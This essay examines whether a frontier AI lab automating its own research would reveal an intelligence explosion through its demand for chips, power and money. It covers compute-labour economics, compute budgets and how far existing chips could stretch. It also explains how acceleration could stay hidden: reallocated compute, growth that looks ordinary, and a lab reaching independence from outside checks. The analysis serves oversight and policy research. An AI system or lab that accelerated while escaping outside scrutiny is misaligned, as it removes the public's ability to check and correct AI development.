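# Whether Rapid Self-Improvement Inside an AI Lab Would Show in Its Demand for Chips, Power and Money

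## The claim that resource needs would reveal a self-improving lab

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use those models for a growing part of their own research. If the models became good enough at it, each generation could help build the next one faster, and progress inside one of these labs could get well ahead of anything the public had seen. The labs get their chips, buildings, electricity and money largely from other firms and from investors. Some argue that these suppliers would notice if a lab were speeding up, because it would need more of everything they provide.

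### What a lab does with its chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training means adjusting them. The lab gives the model text and other data, or problems with checkable answers, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly after each attempt to improve the next one. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power and cooling. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it involves. "Compute" is a looser term for computing capacity, measured in either chips or operations.

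Researchers test most ideas at a small scale before trying them in a large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers usually develop an improvement. They design it, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, and watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. If it works, they add it to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay everything else. The experiments also use chips, often on ideas that fail.

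Labs also use compute for inference, which means running a model after its training. Answering customers takes compute, and their payments, along with investors' money, buy more chips. A lab also runs models for its own staff, often before releasing them or without releasing them at all, which is called internal deployment. Much of this use now involves agents, which are models that work through a task on their own by writing code, running it and checking the results. An agent doing research needs compute to run and more compute for any experiment it starts. These two uses make up a lab's research compute, which excludes the final training of a product and serving customers.

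### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Automation of AI research and development (R&D) means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same, with little or no human work. Some researchers think this loop could produce an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. One stage need not lead to the next. A lab could automate most of its research and still have people choosing the direction, and even a loop that needed no people could slow down if each improvement proved harder to find than the last.

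Chan and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, concentrate on an explosion driven by software, meaning better algorithms, data and code. They do so partly because it could happen faster. A lab can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The software route would also be harder for outsiders to notice, because it could begin without any new buildings.

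The longest data series on how much of this had already happened covers Anthropic's software. In early 2025 AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code accepted into the company's codebase. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent. Code is only part of research, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. By a broader measure, which Chan and colleagues take from the company's reporting, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

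Until June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its human staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

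Neither company had fully automated the process of improving its AI. In June Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet" and that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

Labs now say openly that they are working towards self-improvement, though they keep many of the details confidential. Anthropic promised in May 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work. In September it followed with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs report how much of their R&D AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the lab divides its compute. OpenAI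 wants the law to require such tracking, of itself and of others. The Japanese lab Sakana AI has gone as far as to set up a research group with recursive self-improvement in its name. And in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

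Outsiders can therefore learn that labs are attempting this without tracking their resource use. They mostly don't know how much faster research is going this quarter than last, or how much of it still involves people. The published figures help, but the labs choose which figures to publish and how to measure them, and can stop publishing them where no law requires it. Labs also withhold a good deal. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Resource use is attractive as a second source because people outside the labs hold much of the evidence for it.

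### The claim and the doubt

In its strongest form, the claim is that a lab whose research is accelerating soon becomes limited by compute rather than people, because it has more good ideas than it can test and more capable agents than it can run. Anthropic expects something close to this. It writes in an essay that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress would depend entirely on how much compute the AI systems had, or on how quickly they found ways to use it more efficiently. It also lists chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid as possible limits on progress even before that point.

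A lab depends on outsiders for chips, power and money. It has to order chips from a manufacturer or rent them from a cloud company. Somebody has to build the data centre and connect it to power, often with a permit from a public authority. The sums are also far too large to find quietly out of savings. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At each step someone outside the lab can ask what the money or power is for, and can refuse. The lab must also keep coming back for more, because an acceleration that depends on compute outgrows each new supply. On this view, a lab cannot outgrow outside checks unseen, however little it publishes, because it needs the cooperation of the people doing the checking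 to grow.

A lab's resource needs might not reveal that it is self-improving, because most of the construction would come before the acceleration, and data centres serving customers look much like those running research agents.

Writing by labs and researchers gives some support for doubting this claim. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could take place "without external visibility", since labs use the relevant systems internally first. Anthropic, discussing how countries might verify a pause in AI development, observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. This is compatible with the same essay's remark about compute setting the pace, because a lab may depend on compute for everything it does while outsiders cannot tell from its purchases what the compute is for.

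An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 showed how freely a lab can redirect its chips. The company restricted where its staff could run a new model, Astra, for security reasons. In the following week, the chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. Total use in that category barely moved, even though what the chips were doing had changed a great deal. OpenAI concluded that compute is flexible and gets put to other uses. These chips moved only from one research job to another, however, and a lab that took chips from paying customers would give up revenue.

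### Four links

For resource needs to give a useful warning, four things have to hold:

1. Acceleration raises the lab's demand for chips, power or money.
2. The rise stands out from baseline growth, the growth in resource use that ordinary business would lead one to expect.
3. Someone who sees the rise understands it and reports it to people who can act.
4. The report comes before the lab reaches independence.

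Economic models of AI research disagree about whether acceleration would increase a lab's demand for chips, power and money, though the strong form of the claim more or less assumes it would. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether compute would hold back a software-driven explosion. If better software let a lab get much more research out of the chips it already had, demand might not rise for some time.

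Steep baseline growth is a problem for this claim. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A compute bill of $10 billion a quarter that quadruples in a year rises by about $4 billion in the next quarter, even without rapid self-improvement.

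At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage used more than $7,000 of agent inference a day. If a lab had 2,000 researchers and each used $7,000 worth every day for ninety days, the total would be about $1.3 billion, less than a third of the ordinary quarterly increase at Anthropic. This comparison mixes figures from two companies and leaves out the experiments that the agents start, which could cost much more. A fully automated lab might also run far more agents. But a lab could go well beyond the automation of 2026 before its agents' running costs alone made its bills look unusual.

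People outside a lab could see its demand for resources rise without understanding why. A chip maker sees orders, a utility sees electrical load and a lender sees a repayment plan, and a boom in customers could explain all three. The person best placed to notice may have no reason to be suspicious, or may welcome the business. Even someone who guessed correctly would need somebody to report it to. Mandatory reporting is a weak substitute for outside detection so far because, according to Chan and colleagues, existing rules either cover internal research use inadequately or don't specify what labs should report.

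The links depend on one another. The larger the rise in demand, the easier it is to spot and the longer it takes to satisfy, which leaves more time for a report to be useful. The claim is therefore strongest for an acceleration that needs a lot of new hardware, and weakest for one that can run for months on existing hardware.

That leaves independence, the point at which a lab no longer needs the consent of suppliers, investors or officials to continue. A lab with full data centres and enough cash for two years may have nothing to ask of anyone, but it is not independent if the utility could still cut off its power, a cloud company could suspend its service or a court could order it to stop. It would become independent only if such actions could no longer halt it. Chan and colleagues give one reason to think this could happen: the ordinary checks on power work only while no actor can vastly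 out-think and out-execute the rest. Outsiders could still intervene in a lab that no longer needs to ask for resources but is not yet independent, but its requests would no longer give them a reason to.

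## Whether faster progress needs more computing

A lab can improve its models by choosing its experiments more carefully or by running more of them. Economists treat research labour and compute as two inputs and ask how well one can substitute for the other. AI agents could multiply a lab's research labour many times over. If labour can replace compute, the lab could speed up using the chips it already has, which would be a software-only acceleration. Otherwise, the agents will produce more ideas than the lab can test, and it will have to buy or rent more compute.

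### The ceiling

A production function is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Tom Davidson uses a standard one, with a constant elasticity of substitution, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one percent.

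If ρ is above 0 (so σ is above 1), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1 − α).

When ρ is negative, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace of progress. If today's compute and labour are both set to 1, today's pace is also 1. If labour L then grows without limit while compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term drops out of the formula, leaving α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so adding researchers without adding compute could never make progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

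The approach to the ceiling is slow. This is how much faster progress becomes, with equal weights and no new chips:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

According to Davidson, estimates from other parts of the economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing gives a σ of 0.7, or a ρ of roughly −0.4. Writers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software-only acceleration would stop early. Ideas also get harder to find, so a lab near its ceiling would slow down without more chips, because each new idea would take more experiments than the last.

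A low ceiling still leaves room for considerable acceleration. At ρ = −0.4, ten times the labour more than doubles the pace of progress, and a lab close to the ceiling would make a year's progress in a little over two months. So even on assumptions that sceptics favour, a lab might not have to buy anything in the early part of an acceleration.

### Four labs, two answers

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on AI labs instead. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

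Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will shift heavily towards compute, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. They therefore compared each lab's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and took the steepness of that relationship as their estimate of σ.

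Measured this way, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A lab with that elasticity could have a software-only intelligence explosion, as long as new ideas didn't become too hard to find.

As models grow, a small experiment may reveal less about what will work in the next big training run. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. They measured this as the lab's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. That factor doesn't affect the estimate if it is constant. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding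 researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

The two answers differ because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing became far cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Over the same years, wages fell as a share of the labs' research spending. If the labs were buying computing, they shifted spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for researchers. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

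Neither result is very secure. The first rests on better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the result were right. The second is harder to defend because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the result. But the assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they were trying to measure.

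The study also assumes that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. It can show how labs traded off human researchers against chips, but AI agents may use chips differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion can happen only if each advance makes the next one so much easier that progress would take off even with a constant number of human researchers. They think that condition is fairly implausible.

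### Reasons to think compute binds late

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, closer to zero than nearly all estimates from other industries. He expects a compute shortage to matter eventually, but not much at the start.

Davidson argues, in part, that the older estimates are a poor guide to an automated lab. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an automated lab might multiply its research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times.

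Estimates of ρ also tend to rise towards zero when economists look at longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms are stuck with their old methods at first and later invent new ones that suit the inputs they now have. A manufacturer may take years or decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

He gives most weight to the argument that a lab needs only one way forward that doesn't depend on scarce compute. Agents might design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve the software that lets a model use tools, which takes little computing. They might also learn more from small experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of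 the compute.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence that good judgement saves compute. It gave models eight research problems and let them choose the experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Models and human experts had the same limit of 40 hours per attempt on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning that on average it needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach a comparable result. The uncertainty range for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

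This partly supports Davidson. The problems were small enough for one chip and gave quick feedback, so the test can't show whether the saving would hold at the scale of a leading model. The 40 hours also excluded the computing the model used for its own thinking. And the best models' speed at matching an expert was improving much faster than the quality of their final results. Their multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while quality was doubling only every 14.6 months.

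Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, which keep growing. Davidson answers that these have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

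I don't want to lean too hard on that record, 

a cautious reader might answer, because so much else was growing at the same time. Labs were hiring quickly, and their hardware was expanding. The Forethought report, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, concedes that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware opened up. With the hardware frozen, that supply would dry up.

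Some evidence suggests that faster progress does need more computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the extreme case, a lab without enough training compute to exploit better algorithms would stop gaining capability until it got more. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small scales, as university groups already do, so a lab short of chips might still make progress.

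In the table above, a lab with a thousand times today's labour progresses about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. With ρ at −0.2, limited compute therefore removes about two-thirds of the lab's potential speed at a stage that Davidson counts as early, though progress is still about ten times as fast as before. Davidson puts the chance of a very large software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines this as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without any new hardware. Effective compute counts gains in efficiency as if they were extra chips. Even a much smaller acceleration would worry an outsider.

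### Whether progress can feed itself

Even with plenty of compute, an acceleration could die out because ideas get harder to find. The Forethought report gives a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and the one after that comes sooner still. If the next doubling instead takes six papers, they need three months, and each later doubling takes longer.

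Economists measure the balance by the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds itself up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of several branches of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The plausible range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and extends below 1 for computer vision. Using averages from this work, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

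That calculation ignores limits on compute, and including them can reverse the result. In the Cobb–Douglas case, Whitfill and Wu's condition amounts to multiplying r by the weight of labour in the formula, since only labour is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, the figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, so progress fades in both. With a weight of 0.55, the figure for language models is 1.04, just enough for progress to keep going, and the one for computer vision is 0.69.

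This correction may be too large, because it assumes that the computing needed for each experiment never falls. If better software reduced it as fast as it reduced the computing needed to run each agent, both inputs would grow and the full r would apply. But if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, the saving cancels out, because the lab uses the same efficiency gains to train bigger models. Whether the correction is too large therefore also depends on the argument about near-frontier experiments.

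The Forethought report's best guess for r is about 1 to 4 from historical data, which it lowers, as a rough adjustment, to about 0.5 to 2 for a lab with a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from a period of rapid growth in compute probably count gains from chips as gains from software. But most estimates miss improvements made after the main stage of training, and including them would raise r.

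Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that r usually combines. Models can become able to do more of the research, and they can need less computing for the parts they already do. An explosion on fixed chips requires both to improve fast enough. If agents can take on more kinds of work but need as much computing as before for each task, the lab only spreads the same computing over more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency part is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations. The model covers only the computing that runs the agents. It leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments, and such a shortage could make an explosion less likely.

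Time is a further limit. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time between one generation of AI and the next rapidly approaches zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though efficiency gains or more chips could shorten that.

### What changes when the lab can buy more

Most of this work is about what a lab could do with the chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a lab that keeps buying more chips. They start with the software loop alone, in which better algorithms produce better models, which then find better algorithms. They measure models' general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They roughly estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made the lab's research at least 15 percent more productive.

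The paper estimates that each point of improvement in Anthropic's models actually raised its engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. This comes from a survey in which the engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, with that gain spread over the 16 points by which the models had improved since early 2025. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, but also finds that the benefit per point has been rising. On this evidence, the software loop had probably not become self-sustaining, but it could soon.

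Cunningham and colleagues then add money to their analysis. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which improve the models further. In the mathematics, this loop adds to the strength of the software loop, so a lab whose software loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration could still get one by spending. They say this is plainly already happening at individual companies, although investment based on expectations funds more of it than revenue does.

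An acceleration that depends on the spending loop requires new chips, so it must leave evidence in the supply chain that outsiders can look for.

### Needing chips and wanting them

Even a lab that could accelerate without more chips would have good reasons to buy them. A worked example shows why. Suppose that

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

and that AI multiplies the lab's research labour by 4. With the same chips, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the lab also gets four times the compute, progress becomes 4 times as fast. To reach that speed without any new chips, it would need about 12 times the labour.

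Each chip also becomes more valuable. In this formula, one percent more compute adds about 0.45 percent to the pace of progress, so once progress is 2.1 times as fast, the same extra chip adds 2.1 times as much. A lab that thought chips were barely worth their price last year would have a strong case for ordering more. Even with different numbers, more labour makes compute more productive unless the two are perfect substitutes, and the effect is stronger when compute is harder to replace with labour.

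AI labour also runs on chips. A lab that wants twice as many agents can wait until they cost half as much to run, or it can buy twice as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect high returns to investment in compute and data if self-sustaining progress is possible, which would attract more investment. This fits how companies have used past gains in training efficiency. They have used some of the gains to make models cheaper, but according to the Forethought report, developers are generally much keener to use them to make models more capable.

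In an experiment by METR that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress largely levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while paying people kept bringing gains. If research agents in general run out of ideas this quickly, a lab has little reason to buy chips to run more of them. It might still want chips to test the ideas they have, or to train larger models.

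These models also leave out AI that speeds up chip design and production. They describe what would be worth buying, but a lab may be short of cash or already be taking every chip its suppliers can deliver. In that case, higher demand might show in the prices the lab offers, or in how far ahead it orders, before it shows in the number of chips it receives.

The difference between needing more compute and wanting it matters most to an outside observer when a lab's purchases stay on their normal path. If faster research needs more compute, such a lab can't be accelerating very much. If the lab only wants more compute, normal purchases are much weaker evidence against acceleration, because the lab might already be accelerating on the chips it has while it waits for more.

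## How much extra research a lab's existing chips could carry

A lab that speeds up its research without buying more computing power has to use the chips it already runs. How much it could speed up depends on what those chips are doing now and how much of that work the lab could give up.

### Where the computing goes

The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024, which Epoch AI pieced together from press reports about documents the company had shared with investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year and about $1.8 billion on inference for its customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of the models OpenAI released took 9.6 percent of the R&D figure. The rest of the R&D spending paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were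 never released. Of OpenAI's whole computing budget, final training took about 7 percent, inference for customers about a quarter, and this other research about two-thirds. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the paper found that final training took 12.3 and 22.6 percent of R&D computing spending.

These shares are measured in dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so research's share of the actual computation was probably smaller.

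Customers seem to have taken a larger share since. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40, according to Epoch AI, which relied on company projections from that December. The figures for 2026 are less detailed. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's accounts list the nearly $10 billion it spent in the third quarter under a single line for compute and infrastructure, which covers more than serving customers.

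Agents working for the lab's own researchers still use a small part of its total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day. Even if 2,000 researchers each used inference at the 90th-percentile rate of $7,000 a day, that would come to $14 million a day, about a tenth of the total. A few percent looks more likely, because the median researcher used less than a tenth of the 90th-percentile amount, and these are customer prices, which include a profit margin.

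That share can grow fast. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed at around $150 to $165 into July and had roughly quadrupled by late August. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If agents took 3 percent of a fixed fleet, three more doublings would bring them to 24 percent, leaving less for other work.

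The experiments that AI agents start may need much more compute than the agents themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, projects that once AI did a leading company's research, the company would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run the AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments, and 20 percent to generate training data.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

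Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla, October 2025) estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

They first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models processed each day. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100 chips running models, about 44 percent of its fleet. These chips could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave 20 trillion, and they settled on 19 trillion.

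The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal one worker's day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, and on that basis OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person one hour. An eight-hour day would take eight times as many, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches.

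Chan and colleagues use the same method to estimate the number of researchers. They assume that OpenAI's inference chips can produce 10 trillion tokens a day and that a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens. The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens models wrote in a test where they worked on AI research problems for up to eight hours. They get 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

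Nobody could have deployed such a workforce in 2026. Denain, Ho and Sevilla count only tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but better models can cost much more. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of guesses about the state of the industry in April, describes Anthropic's Mythos as substantially more expensive to run. If an expert-level model needed ten times as much computing per token and ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the workforce would shrink from 20 million to 200,000.

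Both estimates also count every chip that was running models, and most of those chips were serving customers. A lab that ran 7 million AI workers would have almost no chips left to serve them, but it would need far fewer workers than that. One percent of the chips would run 70,000 workers on the central estimate and 4,000 at the bottom of the range, while all the frontier labs together employed only about 10,000 people. A lab could therefore multiply its research workforce several times over with little effect on its customers.

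The number of agents a fleet of chips can run is also growing faster than the fleet itself. According to Epoch AI, the industry's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An observer who counts chips, or even the operations they can perform, will underestimate the growth in AI labour.

On the same 2025 figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s for research and training. Shared out for experiments, that is about 300 chips for each of 2,000 human researchers, but less than a tenth of a chip for each of 7 million AI workers. How much the AI workers could achieve with so little depends on how well labour can replace compute. Phil Trammell adds, in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

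Signs of this gap have already appeared. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast by April 2026, but sped up AI progress as a whole by only 15 to 20 percent, partly because experiments need compute too. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August as use of its coding agents grew, although its compute supply had also grown. If agents keep adding to the queue of experiments, the lab will want to run some of them on the chips that now serve its customers.

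### Taking chips from customers

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for R&D and 40 for customers, much like Anthropic in 2025. If it moves 20 units from customers to R&D, R&D compute rises by a third, to 80 units, and customer compute falls by half, to 20. The lab has bought no new chips, and its power use stays about the same because the same chips are running in the same buildings.

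That is a large sacrifice for the gain in research speed. With the weights from the worked example in the previous section, a third more compute makes progress only about 14 percent faster, while four times the AI labour makes it about twice as fast. Even if progress depended only on the number of experiments, a third more compute would speed it up by only a third. A lab would therefore have reason to expand its AI workforce first, and to take compute from customers only when a shortage of experiments was clearly holding back progress.

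The lab can also move only a limited amount of compute. Shifting all 40 units from customers to R&D would raise R&D compute by two-thirds, and the lab could do this only once. It may not control some of those chips, because cloud companies sell access to the labs' models through their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this part at roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If the lab couldn't move that share, it could raise R&D compute by at most 50 percent. Commercial success raises the limit. A lab with 30 units on R&D and 70 on customers could more than triple its R&D compute if it stopped serving customers entirely.

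A growing lab can give R&D more chips without taking any from customers. If its fleet quadruples in a year, 100 units become 141 after three months. If all 41 new units went to R&D, it would have 101, compared with 85 under the old split. Customers would keep their 40 but not get the 17 they would have gained under that split.

Efficiency gains free up chips as well. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the lab's own costs fell at that rate, today's customers would need only half as many chips for the same work in a little over three months. But customers usually want more work done, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has been rising faster than costs have been falling, so total spending keeps climbing. A lab that used the freed chips for research would therefore disappoint customers who wanted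 to increase their usage, but it wouldn't have to cut anyone off.

A lab inside a larger company has more chips to draw on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of those in operation. The rest served Google's cloud customers and its other products. Google could shift some of that compute to DeepMind without ordering more chips. Outsiders know so little about how much of Google's compute DeepMind uses that Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and DeepMind's compute could double and still fall within that range.

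### Against ordinary growth

A lab could also buy the extra chips instead of taking them from serving customers. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how fast the lab was already growing. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts and then to 1.9. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI. Josh You estimates similar growth in the two labs' spending in 2026, at three- to fourfold a year.

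If a fleet grows g-fold a year, ordinary growth takes 12 × ln(f) / ln(g) months to make it f times as large:

| Rise in the lab's total compute | Fleet tripling each year | Fleet quadrupling each year |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.0 months | 1.6 months |
| One third | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |
| Doubling | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 20 months |

Suppliers see growth in the whole fleet, and because research uses only part of it, a rise in R&D compute is a smaller percentage rise in what they see. To raise R&D compute by a third without taking any from its customers, the lab in the example needs 20 new units. These make the fleet a fifth larger, which is at most two months of ordinary growth. Doubling its R&D compute would take 60 new units, or four to five months of growth. From outside, this could look like an early delivery.

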